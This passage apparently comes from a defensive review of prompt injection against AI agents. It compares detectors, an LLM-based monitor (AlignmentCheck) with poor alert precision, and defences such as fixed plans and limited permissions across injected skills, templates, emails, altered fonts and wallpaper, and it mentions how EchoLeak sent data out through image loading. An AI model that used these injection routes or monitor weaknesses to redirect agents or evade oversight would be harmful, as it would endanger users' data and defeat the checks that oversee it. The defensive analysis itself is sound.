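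Detectors trained on one collection of sessions did no better than chance on another. Those that scored best on the first had apparently learned its quirks, such as stock wording from the templates behind its computer-generated sessions. Meta's AlignmentCheck monitor did better on unfamiliar sessions. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, and it needs no training on past attacks. With an open model, though, fewer than 10% of its alerts would be correct at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 32% would be correct on one collection and about 5% on the other.

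Abbasi and colleagues tested simple detectors and one released monitor, so commercial products may do better. But the same arithmetic applies to any product, and a company that buys one should ask how many false alerts it raises on the company's own sessions. It also applies to checks that run before an action, where each false alert interrupts the user or blocks legitimate work.

### Which defence helps with which artifact

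None of these studies compared the defences across different kinds of adopted artifact, so the table below is inferred from how each defence works.

| Artifact | Training the model | Fixed plans and origin labels | Limited permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill or plugin | Helps only if a step is plainly harmful, because the model is supposed to follow the skill | Little help if the planner reads the skill as guidance | The most useful of the three, if the skill gets only the access its purpose requires |
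| Template or instruction file | Helps when a step doesn't fit the project | A poor fit when the files contain the steps | Useful, for example by running the project where the agent has no passwords |
| Email, shared document or invitation | Helps, and researchers have tested this most | A good fit, because the plan can leave out sending or deleting before the agent reads anything | Useful for restricting which files the agent can open and who can receive them |
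| Altered font | Helps if the hidden text is a command, but not if it is a false fact | Hidden commands can't add steps, but false facts still get through | Limits the damage |
| Altered wallpaper | Uncertain, because most of this training and testing concerns text | A fixed plan limits the agent to planned actions, but the picture may still mislead it | Limits the damage, though hiding the wallpaper is simpler |

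A fixed plan suits work with email and shared documents because the user's request usually makes the steps clear. If someone asks for a summary of unread messages, the steps are to fetch the messages, summarise them and show the result. A stranger's email can't add a step that forwards them. A fixed plan alone might not have stopped EchoLeak, however, because the data left when the browser loaded an image in Copilot's answer. Showing the answer was a legitimate step, so the vendor would still have had to block outside images.

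A fixed plan doesn't solve the problem for skills. A skill is useless unless the planner can read it, but then any harmful instruction in it reaches the one model that the design assumes no attacker can influence. Marketplace scanning removes some harmful skills before anyone installs them, and permissions have to limit what the rest can do.

The evidence is weakest for these installed artifacts. Dziemian and colleagues planted attacks in tool outputs, files and web pages. Their coding scenarios, which used copies of real projects, come closest to a template that a user has adopted. Foerster and colleagues tested attacks through adverts in a browser. Wu and colleagues left malicious tools out of their study, and INTACT doesn't yet track content that browser extensions add to a page. Someone who installs a skill therefore depends mainly on limited permissions, and none of these studies measured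 how well such limits contain a harmful skill.
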